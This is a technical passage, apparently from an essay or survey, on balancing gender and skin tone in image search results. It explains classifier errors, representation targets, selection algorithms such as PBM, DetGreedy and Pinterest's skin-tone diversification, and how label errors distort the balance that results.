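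So something correlated with skin tone must be responsible. Hair length seemed a likely cause, since 29 of the 33 misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair. The service correctly classified 75% of darker-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair, compared with 90% and 99.5% of lighter-skinned women. Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women (72% against 46%). By these figures, giving both groups the same mix of hair lengths would close a bit less than a third of the accuracy gap.

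The team then trained other classifiers on crops that showed no hair, and the gap remained. With one set of features, the classifiers recognised about 80% of lighter-skinned women and 66% of darker-skinned women. The team concluded that hair length was not the cause. That seems too strong, since the original service may still have used hair even if classifiers that cannot see it also show a gap. The team also analysed a network they had built, which seemed to rely on lips, eyes and cheeks, and found that make-up was a strong sign of "female".

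Krishnan and colleagues examined face shape instead. They marked 68 points on each of 7,000 faces and used a program to sort the faces into two clusters by those points. When they did this for Black faces alone, the clusters did not separate women from men well, so they infer that Black women's and men's faces are unusually similar in shape. However, the clusters do not show what the networks respond to, and the people who labelled the same pictures could evidently tell women from men.

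Clothing and setting affect a classifier's labels when the crop includes them. When Girrbach and colleagues checked their labels by hand, they found cases where the classifier had assigned a gender from clothes alone, with the person mostly hidden. In an occupation search, a classifier that treats a hard hat as a sign of a man will tend to mislabel women on building sites, and balancing is supposed to show more of these anti-stereotypical images. None of these experiments measures how often such mislabeling happens.

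### Reading skin tone from a photograph

Skin-tone software starts with the same face detector. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025) describes a typical sequence. The program locates points on the face, uses them to mask everything except skin, and assigns the skin's colour to a class. Masking removes the eyes, lips and background, but the lighting on the face still affects the measured colour.

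Lighting is a serious problem for skin-tone classifiers because lighting and skin tone both affect the brightness of a face in a photo. Muthukumar and colleagues split the colours of their portraits into brightness and hue, and found that practically all the variation between light and dark skin was in brightness. Camera settings change brightness too, and Buolamwini and Gebru add that the defaults often suit lighter skin, so darker faces are more likely to be badly exposed.

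The earlier example of the typology angle, skin at about 40 degrees ("intermediate"), gives a sense of the size of the error. If the camera lets in half as much light, one step on a photographer's exposure scale, lightness falls from 65 to about 48 and yellowness from 18 to about 14. The angle becomes −7 degrees, and the same person is now "brown", two groups darker. (This ignores the automatic corrections that most cameras make, which can shift the result either way.)

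Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, checked whether heavy image compression harms some skin tones more than others. They used a model to estimate each person's place on the ten-step Monk scale from everyday photographs. Some images did not match their labels, typically because a light-skinned person stood in shadow. For those images, they instead used the typology angle, measured only on the lit side of the face, to choose their examples. They do not report how often label and image disagreed.

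Restricting the measurement to the lit side helps with shadows but not with a photograph that is too dark all over. They also had an average of 167 photographs per person, so they could summarise the label over many lighting conditions. A search engine or stock library often can't do this because it has only one picture of a person.

Classifiers also have few examples of dark skin to learn from. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) ran a classifier for the ten-step Monk scale on several widely used face datasets and found few people on steps 6 to 10 in any of them, including those designed for fairness testing. Hurtik and Sochor's estimator, by contrast, placed 91 of 105 people on those steps and none on steps 3 or 4. The photographs were different, so both counts could be right. But both come from software, and without human labels nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the people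 photographed and how much from the estimators.

### Testing a classifier on the collection at hand

Error rates measured on a benchmark may not hold for a new collection of images. Buolamwini and Gebru called the portraits in their benchmark an "optimistic sample" and expected more errors on ordinary photographs. Benchmarks also tend to leave out images in which no face was detected. Their mix of women and men may differ greatly from the new collection's, which would change the precision of the labels even if the error rates stayed the same.

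The remedy is to label a sample of the collection by hand. It should be a random draw from each pile that the classifier produced: the images labelled "woman", those labelled "man" and those without a label. Several people should judge each image without seeing the classifier's answer, and they need the option "unsure". The "woman" pile gives the label precision $p$, and the other piles together, weighted by size, give the leakage rate $\ell$. If the classifier labelled a share $s$ of the collection "woman", the true share of women is about

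$$\hat{\pi} = s\,p + (1-s)\,\ell$$

For the earlier collection of 100 images, this gives 0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.027 = 0.20, the correct share of women. Dividing $s\,p$ by $\hat{\pi}$ gives the share of women the classifier labelled correctly, here 90%.

Two hundred images labelled "woman" are enough to estimate a precision of 70% to within about six percentage points. Leakage is harder to estimate. At a rate of 2.7%, a sample of 200 would contain about five women, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Small groups need oversampling. Dark-skinned women made up 3% of Celis and Keswani's images, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 30, too few to estimate that group's error rates well.

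Girrbach and colleagues checked their labels on 648 images spread over the gender and racial groups that the classifier had assigned. Two people labelled every image. They found no woman labelled as a man or the reverse, and all the gender disagreements involved "unclear" or "mixed". For race, the classifier agreed with people about as well as the two people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.64 against 0.65), so a better classifier could hardly have scored higher. A check like this can still miss rare errors, since zero mistakes in 300 images would be compatible with an error rate of 1%.

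Checking one classifier against another saves labour, but their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are correct if both were trained on similar images. Both may, for example, label women with short hair as men.

Part of the sample should come from the top of the relevance ranking for several different queries, since the selected images will come from there. A classifier that is 97% accurate over a whole stock library may do much worse on the first hundred results for "firefighter", where Kay and colleagues' human labellers also struggled.

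## Setting a target and selecting the images

Once every image has a label, we still have to decide what share of the selected set each group should have and which images to take. We assume for now that all the labels are correct. Even then, different targets produce very different sets, and some selection methods reduce relevance more than others.

### The choice of target

Suppose a stock library has to fill a page of 20 images for the query "engineer". Women are 45% of all the people in its pictures but 30% of those in pictures that fit the query, and they hold 15% of the country's engineering jobs. (These figures are invented.)

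| Target | Share of women | Women on a page of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 10 |
| Share in the whole collection | 45% | 9 |
| Share among images that fit the query | 30% | 6 |
| Share in the workforce | 15% | 3 |
| Declared by the user, for example | 40% | 8 |

Equal shares need no statistics and don't depend on whose pictures the library acquired. Kong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval*, choose equal shares because a collection may already favour one group, and a target copied from it would preserve that bias. One objection is that showing ten women among 20 engineers exaggerates how many engineers are women. This matters more if people read the page as a depiction of the workforce than if they read it as a set of examples to choose from.

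The two collection-based targets correspond to two standard notions of fairness, which Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) explain in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, a paper on how LinkedIn ranks job candidates. Matching the whole collection achieves "demographic parity", meaning that every group has the same chance of appearing, whatever the query. If the target matches only the candidates who meet the search criteria, qualified people have the same chance whatever their group, which is called "equal opportunity". LinkedIn chose this second target, partly so that a recruiter who learns the gender mix of a talent pool sees the same mix in the top results.

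This argument applies well to job candidates, who each have an interest in being seen, but less well to pictures of engineers. If photographers rarely take pictures of women engineers, the target of 30% reproduces that imbalance in the results. Some evaluations of image search still use the collection's shares as the target. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) compares the top 100 images with the shares in the dataset, so if 90% of a dataset's people were men, a result with 90 men would get a perfect score.

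Kong and colleagues show the difference with the query "engineer". CLIP, the model that matches images with text, tended to score pictures of men higher. When they removed the parts of its image descriptions most closely tied to gender, the scores hardly depended on gender any more, but the results still contained more men because the collection did. Across 45 occupations, the gap between the shares of men and women clustered around 0.4, or about 70 men to 30 women, which they say is the gap in the collection. (Elsewhere they give the collection's ratio of men to women as 61 to 49, a much smaller gap.) Making the scores independent of gender therefore leaves the results near the collection's shares, and any other target needs a selection step.

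Population shares have the advantage of accuracy, but using them requires choosing a population. Nizam and Davis use worldwide statistics by default when they generate images, and let the user choose a country instead. In one example for "doctor", a language model returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. On a page of 20, that comes to 11, 4, 1 and 4 images. No such statistics exist for "a happy person", so their system uses equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types.

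They mainly propose that the user declare the target. They argue that accepted definitions of fairness conflict, so software should record which one it used and measure how closely the result matches it. This makes the choice visible, but they concede that a user may declare a biased target. Declaring a target suits someone building a dataset better than someone searching for images, who will nearly always get the default.

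No target is right for every purpose. Equal shares seem reasonable for a page meant to avoid reinforcing a stereotype, each group's share of the workforce for a page meant to inform people about the workforce, and each group's share of the suitable images for a library that wants to treat its contributors equally.

### Maximising relevance within limits

With a target in hand, the selection becomes an optimisation problem. Mehrotra and Celis write it as follows. Each of the $m$ images has a relevance score $w_i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the image is selected and 0 if it is not. The task is to

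$$\text{maximise} \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i = n \quad \text{and} \quad L_g \le \sum_{i \in G_g} x_i \le U_g \ \text{ for every group } g$$

Here $n$ is the size of the selected set, $G_g$ is the set of images in group $g$, and $L_g$ and $U_g$ are the minimum and maximum number of images allowed from that group. Setting $L_g$ and $U_g$ to 10 for both women and men gives equal shares on a page of 20.

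If every image belongs to exactly one group, this is easy to solve. An algorithm can take the $L_g$ highest-scoring images from each group, then fill the remaining places with the highest-scoring images left, skipping any group that has reached its upper limit.

The limits need not force an exact match. Mehrotra and Celis set the lower limits to zero and the upper limits to

$$U_g = n(1-\alpha) + n\,\alpha\,t_g$$

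where $t_g$ is the target share and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 there is no constraint, and at 1 the set must match the target exactly. For a page of 20 with equal shares, $\alpha = 0.5$ allows up to 15 men, and so requires at least five women.

### Ten images by hand

Suppose the collection has only ten images, four of women and six of men, and the page has room for six.

| Image | Shows | Relevance | No constraint | Collection share (40% women) | Equal shares |
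|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | man | 0.95 | in | in | in |
| B | man | 0.92 | in | in | in |
| C | man | 0.90 | in | in | in |
| D | woman | 0.86 | in | in | in |
| E | man | 0.84 | in | in | |
| F | man | 0.80 | in | | |
| G | woman | 0.77 | | in | in |
| H | man | 0.70 | | | |
| I | woman | 0.62 | | | in |
| J | woman | 0.40 | | | |
| Total | | | 5.27 | 5.24 | 5.02 |

Without a constraint, the page shows five men and one woman. Matching the collection's 40% share of women would take 2.4 women, which rounds down to two, so G replaces F, with a loss of 0.03. Equal shares also require replacing E with I, which loses another 0.22 and brings the total loss to 0.25, or just under 5%.

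The loss from the second swap is about seven times the loss from the first, because each successive swap adds a weaker image and removes a stronger one than the swap before. Including a fourth woman would increase the loss by a further 0.50.

Not all of this loss is real. If the model scores pictures of women lower for "engineer", as CLIP did, G may fit the query as well as F. The formula uses both relevance scores and labels as if they were correct.

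### Splitting the collection

The simplest procedure is AUTOLABEL, which Celis and Keswani built to compare with their own method. A gender classifier labels each image in the collection "male" or "female". The program then sorts each group by relevance and fills half the page with the top images from each, so a set of 50 has 25 from each group. From the ten images above, it selects A, B and C from the group labelled "male" and D, G and I from the group labelled "female".

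AUTOLABEL sets aside no places for images without a visible gender, so each silhouette or cartoon takes a place meant for whichever gender the classifier assigns to it.

Kong and colleagues deal with this in their procedure, Post-hoc Bias Mitigation (PBM), which splits the images three ways: men, women and "not applicable". It then fills the page in rounds:

1. Find the most relevant remaining image in each of the three parts.
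2. Average the scores of the man and the woman.
3. If that average is higher than the score of the "not applicable" image, add the man and the woman as a pair. Otherwise, add the "not applicable" image alone.
4. Repeat until the page is full.

Suppose the ten images are joined by two silhouettes, X with a score of 0.83 and Y with 0.78. The first pair, A and D, averages 0.905, and the second, B and G, averages 0.845, so both go in. The third pair, C and I, averages 0.76, which is lower than either silhouette's score, so X and Y take the last two places. The page now shows two men, two women and two silhouettes, with a total relevance of 5.11. PBM has kept the numbers of men and women equal without using image I.

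PBM's weakness is that it counts only pictures with a visible gender. A page with one man, one woman and 18 silhouettes would have no gender gap by Kong and colleagues' measure. This may be acceptable for "firefighter", where silhouettes are common, but any claim that the page is balanced should include the number of such images.

PBM needs only the scores and the labels, so it works with any search model. The labels can come from a trained classifier or from CLIP itself.

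### Rewards and penalties

Fixed numbers are hard constraints, so a page that doesn't meet them is not a valid solution. Soft constraints instead give every possible page a score that combines relevance with balance.

One kind of score rewards sets that draw on several groups. Celis and Keswani tested a version, AUTOLABEL-RWD, that they adapted from work on summarising documents. If higher relevance scores are better, the score of a set $S$ is

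$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i + \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in S \cap G_g} w_i}$$

Because of the square root, each additional image from the same group adds less to the second term. If the page already has A, adding B raises the term by about 0.39, while adding D, the first woman, raises it by 0.93. On the ten images, the best page with one woman scores 8.30, the best with two scores 8.42 and the best with three scores 8.18. The method therefore selects the page with two women. It rewards mixing in general but doesn't set a target.

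In the published version, Celis and Keswani define relevance scores so that smaller is better, and their program picks the image that makes the total smallest. If the scores are positive, this would turn the reward for mixing groups into a penalty. This may be a slip in the write-up, but in their tests the method gave nearly the same balance as no balancing at all.

The other kind of score subtracts a penalty that grows with distance from the target. Mehrotra and Celis maximise

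$$\sum_{i} w_i x_i - \lambda\,\bar{w}\,D(p, t)$$

where $p$ is the set of group shares on the page, $t$ is the target and $\bar{w}$ is the average relevance in the collection. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another. It is zero if they match. The number $\lambda$ sets how much balance counts.

With equal shares as the target, $D$ is 0.243 for one woman in six, 0.057 for two and zero for three. Applied to the ten images, the method does not change the page while $\lambda$ is below about 0.2. Above that it selects two women, and above about 5 it selects three. An engineer who tries values of 1, 2 and 4 would get the same page each time. On another query, with different scores, these changes would happen at different values of $\lambda$. Mehrotra and Celis point out that no fixed $\lambda$ guarantees a particular level of balance.

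A hard constraint fixes the balance and lets the loss of relevance vary from query to query, whereas a penalty limits that loss and lets the balance vary.

### Ranked lists

A page of results can contain ten women and ten men and still list all the men first. Geyik and colleagues therefore want a ranked list to be balanced at every depth. If a group's target share is $p$, then for every $k$ the group should have at least $pk$ (rounded down) and at most $pk$ (rounded up) of the first $k$ places.

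DetConstSort, one of four proposed algorithms, guarantees each group's minimum. It counts through the positions until a group's minimum rises by one, then places that group's best unused image in the next empty slot. The position where the minimum rose becomes the lowest place that image may occupy. The new image then moves up past lower-scoring ones, as long as none of them drops below its own limit.

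With a target of 60% men and 40% women for the ten images, the men's minimum first rises at position two, so A takes the first slot. The women's minimum first rises at position three, so D takes the second slot with a deadline of position three. B comes next. It scores higher than D, and D can still drop to third place, so they swap. C also scores higher than D, but D has reached its deadline, so C stays in fourth place. The first six results are A, B, D, C, G and E. These are the same images as in the collection-share column above, but in this order women are never left out at the top for longer than the target allows.

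Rounding down disadvantages small groups. A group with a 3% share has no guaranteed place until position 34, because 3% of 33 is less than one. A page of 20 images could therefore include none from that group.

LinkedIn used a simpler algorithm, DetGreedy, in its Recruiter product. At each position, if any group is about to fall below its minimum, DetGreedy takes the best candidate from such a group. Otherwise it takes the best candidate from any group still below its maximum. DetGreedy can miss a minimum when there are four or more groups, but LinkedIn was balancing only gender. In a three-week test in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, the share of searches that met the minimum at every depth rose from 33% to 95%, with no significant change in the number of messages that recruiters sent or that candidates accepted.

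### Varied images within each group

The procedures so far could fill the women's half of a page with ten nearly identical photographs. In *Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization*, Celis, Keswani and colleagues (2018) combine group limits with a preference for images that differ from one another. They draw the set at random from a determinantal point process, which makes a set's probability proportional to the determinant of a table of similarities between its images. For two images of equal quality with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$, so a pair with a similarity of 0.2 is about five times as likely to be drawn as a pair with a similarity of 0.9.

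A varied set of images can still be unbalanced, since two pictures of men can differ in background, pose and colour. The method therefore allows only sets that meet the limits for each group. Celis and colleagues found that the constrained samples were almost as varied as unconstrained ones.

### When a group has too few images

Every hard constraint depends on each group having enough suitable images. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that if a group has far too few suitable images to fill half a page, PBM has to select images that don't fit the query. They consider this a minor problem for web search, where collections are huge.

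The problem is bigger for narrow queries. Celis and Keswani also tested AUTOLABEL on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using facial features as queries. One was "mustache", which applies only to men in that collection. Requiring equal shares of men and women fills half of the results with women who have no moustache, so AUTOLABEL met the constraint but returned images that didn't match the query.

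When a group has too few relevant images to meet the target, a program can drop the constraint for queries that plainly concern one gender, show a shorter page, or set a minimum relevance score and accept whatever balance remains. Geyik and colleagues suggest giving the place to the next-best group. All of these options abandon the target for some queries, probably those where the group was already scarce. Recording when this happens is useful because the average over all queries can hide it.

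### Combining gender and skin tone

A selection can meet separate constraints on gender and skin tone and still leave out a combined group. For example, a page with ten light-skinned women and ten dark-skinned men has equal shares of each gender and each skin tone but shows no dark-skinned women. However, a list that is fair to every combined group is also fair to the broader groups they make up, as Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) note in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*.

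But balancing gender and skin tone together multiplies the number of groups. Two genders and two skin-tone groups make four combinations. The six Fitzpatrick types make 12, and the ten steps of the Monk scale make 20. With 20 combinations, equal shares on a page of 20 would mean one image for each. Some combinations may also have no suitable images, as in the 35 occupations whose top results included no dark-skinned person of the less common gender.

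An intermediate option keeps separate limits for gender and skin tone and adds a minimum for one or two combinations that would otherwise disappear. The problem then no longer splits into independent lists, so taking the best images from each group in turn may not find the best page. With three or more attributes, even checking whether any page meets all the limits can take impractically long in the worst case.

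### Skin-tone diversification at Pinterest

Pinterest, a site where people collect and search for images, describes its own system in detail in *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023). The researchers say it is, to their knowledge, the first deployment of its kind. The site then had over 460 million monthly users and more than 11 billion images, videos and products.

The system first decides whether to intervene. It intervenes for fashion and beauty queries but not for home decor queries, where skin tone is irrelevant. A computer vision model has already estimated a skin-tone range for each image, and the search index stores these estimates.

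Pinterest's first method, in October 2020, was a round-robin. The program makes a separate list for each skin-tone range, leaves out images below a relevance threshold, and takes the top image from each list in turn. Images without visible skin keep their original positions. When a list runs out, the program can skip it or merge the remaining lists into two, one for lighter and one for darker skin. Silva and colleagues warn that a threshold can be unfair if the relevance model gives lower scores to images of people with some skin tones.

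A round-robin ignores how much relevance each turn costs. In 2021 Pinterest replaced it in search with a determinantal point process, here used to rank images and not to sample them. The program builds the list one image at a time, choosing the image that adds most to

$$2\theta \sum_{i \in S} u_i + \log \det K_S$$

where $u_i$ is an image's relevance and $K_S$ is the table of similarities, based on skin tone, among the images chosen so far. A high $\theta$ favours relevance, and a very low one brings back something like the round-robin. To save time, the program compares each candidate only with the last few images chosen.

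Neither method can show an image that the search never fetched, so the engineers also changed the earlier stage, which cuts billions of images down to a few hundred or thousand. In one version, the search keeps widening until it has a minimum number of images in each range or reaches a limit. In another, it keeps a separate bucket of the best matches for each range, so that those matches cannot drop out before ranking.

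Pinterest measures success by the share of queries for which every skin-tone range appears among the top ten images that show skin. The round-robin raised this share by 250% in search and increased user engagement. The later change to fetching added another 14%. Silva and colleagues do not publish the starting share for search, but it was at most 29%, because a 250% increase from anything higher would exceed 100%.

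This test is much easier to pass than one requiring equal shares. With four skin-tone ranges, a page with seven light-skinned people and one person from each of the other three ranges would pass. The measure also seems to rely on the same estimated skin tones as the selection. If so, an image with the wrong label counts as a success in both the selection and the measurement, although Pinterest also asked staff to compare pages by eye before each launch.

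## How label errors change the selected set

A balance constraint fixes how many images with each label appear on a page. When some labels are wrong, the mix of people on the page differs from the mix of labels, and a short formula gives the size of the difference.

### From labelled share to true share

Suppose a share $c$ of the selected images carry the label "woman". Of those images, a share $p$ (the label precision) really show women. Of the rest, a share $\ell$ (the leakage rate) show women too. Women's true share of the page is therefore

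$$\text{true share} = c\,p + (1-c)\,\ell$$

For the earlier page of 20 images, with $c$ = 0.5, $p$ = 0.69 and $\ell$ = 0.027, this gives 36%, or about seven women.

The page meets its target only if it has as many men labelled "woman" as women labelled "man". When the target is equal shares, women fall short of 50% by half the difference between the two labels' false discovery rates. Here the rate is 31% for "woman" and 2.7% for "man", so the shortfall is 14 percentage points.

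Missing the target doesn't mean that balancing did harm. To judge that, we need to know what the page would have looked like without the constraint. Assume for now that relevance has nothing to do with gender or with the classifier's errors. An unbalanced page then has roughly the same mix as the collection. If the classifier labelled a share $s$ of the collection "woman", women's true share of the unbalanced page is $s\,p + (1-s)\,\ell$. Subtracting this from the first formula gives the effect of balancing:

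$$\text{change} = (c - s)(p - \ell)$$

The first bracket is the share of places where the constraint swaps an image labelled "man" for one labelled "woman". The second is the average net number of women added per swap. In the example, 100 swaps would add 69 women and remove about three.

Precision is higher than leakage for any classifier that does better than guessing, so the sign of the change depends on the first bracket. Balancing lowers women's share exactly when $s$ is larger than $c$, that is, when the classifier labels a larger share of the collection "woman" than the target. The program then swaps in the wrong direction, replacing images labelled "woman" with images labelled "man".

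A poor classifier can also leave balancing with almost no effect. Celis and Keswani report a 30% error rate for the gender classifier they ran on their occupation images. If that rate were the same for both genders, showing equal numbers of images labelled male and female would raise a group's actual share of the page from 35% to only 37%.

### Missing the target for a rare group

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 images in a collection show women, and a classifier is right 95% of the time for both genders. On average, it labels 47.5 of the 50 women and 47.5 of the 950 men as "woman", so precision is 50%. Leakage is only 0.3%, because the 905 images labelled "man" include 2.5 women.

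The table shows what different targets do to a page of 100 images from this collection.

| Target for women | Images labelled "woman" | Images that show women |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| 5%, their true share in the collection | 5 | 2.8 |
| 15% | 15 | 7.7 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 25.1 |

With equal shares, the page has about 25 women and 75 men. That is about five times as many women as it would have without balancing, but only half as many as the labels indicate. Whoever built the page will believe it has 50 of each unless someone checks it without relying on the same classifier.

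Some relevance is also lost without improving gender balance. The constraint makes about 40 swaps, and about half of them replace a man with a less relevant man. Changing the target can't fix this, because even a page made up entirely of images labelled "woman" would be half men. Raising the classifier's accuracy to 99% does help, increasing precision to 84% and the number of women on the equal-shares page to about 42.

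The 5% row is more worrying. Someone who knows that women make up 5% of the collection and wants the page to match would ask for five women in 100. But the classifier has labelled 9.5% of the collection "woman", so the program removes some of those images, and women's true share drops from 5% to 2.8%. With the same classifier and collection, a different target gives women five times their original share.

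This risk applies generally to small groups with a proportional target. If error rates are equal, more people from the large group are mislabeled as members of the small group than the reverse, so the classifier overcounts the small group. Setting the target to the small group's share in the classifier's labels, here 9.5%, avoids the damage, but only because the constraint then has no effect.

### Making an imbalance worse

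Mehrotra and Celis found that even a target of equal shares can reduce a minority's share. In a simulation, they selected 100 of 500 candidates, aiming for equal numbers from a minority (40% of the candidates) and a majority. Both groups had the same score distribution, so selecting by score alone favoured neither.

Each candidate also had a probability of belonging to the minority, which was close to 0.6 for seven elevenths of the candidates and close to 0.05 for the rest. The label-based methods assigned each candidate to the more likely group and treated that guess as correct.

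Mehrotra and Celis measured balance by the risk difference, which runs from 0 to 1 (a perfect match):

$$F = 1 - \min_g t_g \cdot \max_{g,h}\left(\frac{n_g}{n\,t_g} - \frac{n_h}{n\,t_h}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the size of the selected set, $n_g$ is the number selected who truly belong to group $g$, and $t_g$ is that group's target share. With two groups and equal targets, this equals one minus the gap between their shares, or twice the smaller share.

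Averaged over 500 runs, the risk difference was about 0.81 without constraints. Under the strictest constraint it fell below 0.7, both for a method with fixed limits and for one with a penalty, which means the selected sets were less balanced than those chosen without constraints.

The formula reproduces this closely. Nearly all the candidates with a probability around 0.6 are above the 0.5 cut-off, so they get the label "minority", although four in ten of them belong to the majority. About 62% of all candidates get this label. The label's precision is 0.60, and the leakage rate is about 0.08.

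Without constraints, the minority's true share is about 40.5%, which gives a risk difference of 0.81. (It is slightly above 40% because a probability can't be negative, and cutting off the low end raises the average.) With equal labelled shares, the true share is

$$0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.08 = 0.34$$

which gives a risk difference of 0.68. To get there, the program removes about 12 of the 62 people labelled "minority" from a typical selection and puts in people labelled "majority", who almost all are.

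Mehrotra and Celis attribute the drop to the label's higher false discovery rate for the minority (about 40%, against 10% for the majority), which leads the methods to pick too many majority candidates. This explains why the result falls short of equal shares, but not why it is worse than not balancing at all. In the rare-group example, the false discovery rates were further apart, at 50% and 0.3%, and balancing still raised women's share fivefold.

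The classifier labelled 62% of the candidates "minority", above the 50% target. If it had labelled only 30% that way, with the same precision and leakage, the minority share would have started at about 24% and risen to the same 34%. The error rates of the two labels determine the minority share of a balanced set, but whether that share is an improvement depends on the share before balancing.

An equal-shares target can reduce women's true share only if the classifier labels more than half of the collection "woman". The services in Gender Shades mostly made the opposite error, labelling women as men, but some classifiers mislabel men more often than women in some groups. The UTKFace-trained network that Bahiru and colleagues tested correctly labelled 88% of East Asian women but only 70% of East Asian men. In a collection of East Asian people with 40% women, it would label 53% of the images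 "woman". Equal labelled shares, though meant to add women, would then slightly lower their true share, from 40% to 38%.

The form of the constraint matters too. Mehrotra and Celis capped both groups, at 50 people each in the strictest setting. A rule that required at least 50 people labelled "minority", with no upper limit, would have left the 62 in place. Unlike a maximum, a minimum for one group can't reduce that group's true share as long as relevance is unrelated to the errors.

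The same problem appears in ranked lists. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, used similar artificial data to rank 25 items out of 500. Three label-based methods, including LinkedIn's DetGreedy, scored at most 0.68 on risk difference under fairly strict constraints, while a ranking without constraints scored about 0.75. The paper's version of risk difference combines the gaps at several depths of the list, so these scores are not directly comparable with the 0.81 and 0.68 above.

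The formula also limits Mehrotra and Celis's claim that a proportional target creates a disparity when one group has noisier labels.

Unequal error rates don't always change a proportional target. Suppose a pool has 200 non-White and 800 White candidates, and the classifier mislabels 20% of the non-White candidates and 5% of the White ones. That is 40 people in each direction, so the classifier still labels 200 people "non-White" and the target stays at 20%.

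If the collection is half non-White and half White, the same error rates do cause a violation, but in the other direction. The classifier labels only 42.5% of the people "non-White". Raising that labeled share to 50% brings the true share of non-White people to about 56%. A group with noisier labels can therefore end up with more or less than its share.

### Moving the imbalance to other people

Overall gender shares can hide errors that affect only some women. For example, a set of 400 images might contain 100 of darker-skinned women, 100 of lighter-skinned women and 200 of men. Suppose the classifier labels 35% of the darker-skinned women and 7% of the lighter-skinned women "man", roughly the rates that Gender Shades measured for IBM's service in 2017. In this simplified example, it labels every man correctly.

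| | In the collection | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" | On a page of 100 with equal labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 100 | 65 | 35 | 28 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 100 | 93 | 7 | 31 |
| Men | 200 | 0 | 200 | 41 |
| Total | 400 | 158 | 242 | 100 |

This collection needed no balancing, since a page of 100 images chosen without regard to gender would have had about 25 darker-skinned women, 25 lighter-skinned women and 50 men. But the classifier labels only 158 of the 400 images as women, so the program adds women to correct a shortage that doesn't exist. Men's share of the page falls to 41%. Lighter-skinned women gain about six places and darker-skinned women only three, so the two groups are no longer equally represented.

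The gap is modest because many of the mislabelled women are still selected, as part of the men's half of the page. This narrows the gap less when women are rarer in the collection. If the collection had 50 women of each skin tone and 300 men, the page would show about 23 darker-skinned and 30 lighter-skinned women. Both groups would have a much larger share of the page than their 12.5% share of the collection, but lighter-skinned women would gain more.

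With more than two groups, label errors can also give places to people the constraint was not meant to help. Ghosh and colleagues re-ranked 3,251 chess players by race and gender so that each group's share of the top places would match its share of all players. White and Asian men were overrepresented in the original ranking. One program, which guessed race from names, labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic and three Hispanic men as White. The re-ranking then gave places meant for Hispanic men to other men, and Hispanic men ended up with a smaller share than in the original ranking.

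This case meets the condition in the formula. The program added 17 false "Hispanic" labels and missed three real ones, so it counted more Hispanic men than there were. A target based on their true share was therefore too low for the number of men labeled Hispanic.

### Errors that depend on relevance

The calculations so far use one precision for all images with a given label. But a page contains only the highest-scoring images, and their labels may be less reliable. The first formula still holds if $p$ and $\ell$ are measured among the selected images, though it can give very inaccurate results if they are measured across the whole collection.

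Mehrotra and Celis give an abstract example with two groups, A and B, where most members of A score higher than most members of B. Some members of A are mislabelled "B". When a program takes the highest-scoring items labelled "B", it mostly picks these members of A, because they outscore the real members of B. If the collection is much larger than the selected set, there are enough mislabelled items to fill most of B's places.

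Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a collection has 500 men and 500 women, and the classifier mislabels 10% of each. Overall precision is 90%, leakage is 10%, and equal labelled shares should give a perfectly balanced page. But suppose the relevance model favours men, so that the 300 images good enough for the page show 250 men and 50 women. Among those 300 images:

- 70 have the label "woman", and 45 of them (64%) show women.
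- 230 have the label "man", and five of them (2%) show women.

If 50 images labelled "woman" and 50 labelled "man" were drawn at random from these 300, about 33 of the 100 would show women. That is more than the 17 without balancing, but fewer than the 50 expected from the overall error rates. In the extreme case where every man outscores every woman, the top 50 images labelled "woman" would all show men.

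The classifier in this example mislabels one man in ten and one woman in ten, whatever their scores. Precision for the label "woman" still drops among the high-scoring images because so many more of them show men. This problem is probably common, since people mostly want to balance queries whose top results favour one gender.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that selecting by the most likely label can fail in a related way. Applied to a page of 20 images, their example has three sets of ten:

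1. Highly relevant images that certainly show men.
2. Equally relevant images that each have a 51% chance of showing a woman.
3. Irrelevant images that certainly show women.

Every image in the second set gets the label "woman". The program fills the page with the first two sets, which satisfy the constraint according to the labels, but only about five of the page's 20 images show women. Precision is about 75% across all 20 images labelled "woman", whether or not they are on the page, but the program selects none of the certain cases.

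Drawing each label at random according to its probability does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, a very large number of relevant images each have a tiny chance of showing a woman. The random draw labels enough of them "woman" to fill half the page, and nearly all of those images show men.

Ghosh and colleagues found errors of this kind in the chess ranking. The program labelled eight high-scoring Asian men as women, and they took up places near the top that the constraint reserved for women. The re-ranking therefore moved real women up less than it would have with correct labels, and women received less attention than in the original ranking. ("Attention" here is an estimate of how much users look at each position in a list.)

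Label errors at the top of a ranking can also inflate a group's share. In a list of startup founders, another program labelled three high-scoring Black men as Asian or White. The re-ranking counted them in those groups and moved two low-scoring Black men to very high positions to compensate, which left Black men overrepresented.

When scores differ between groups, noisier labels do not always make the result worse. In a second simulation, Mehrotra and Celis selected 100 of 2,000 job candidates, aiming for proportional representation from a pool in which Black candidates had unfairly low scores. They flipped the recorded race of a growing share of candidates, up to half, at which point recorded race was random. The label-based methods scored between 0.94 and 0.98 with no noise and between 0.82 and 0.87 with random labels, but their scores did not fall steadily in between.

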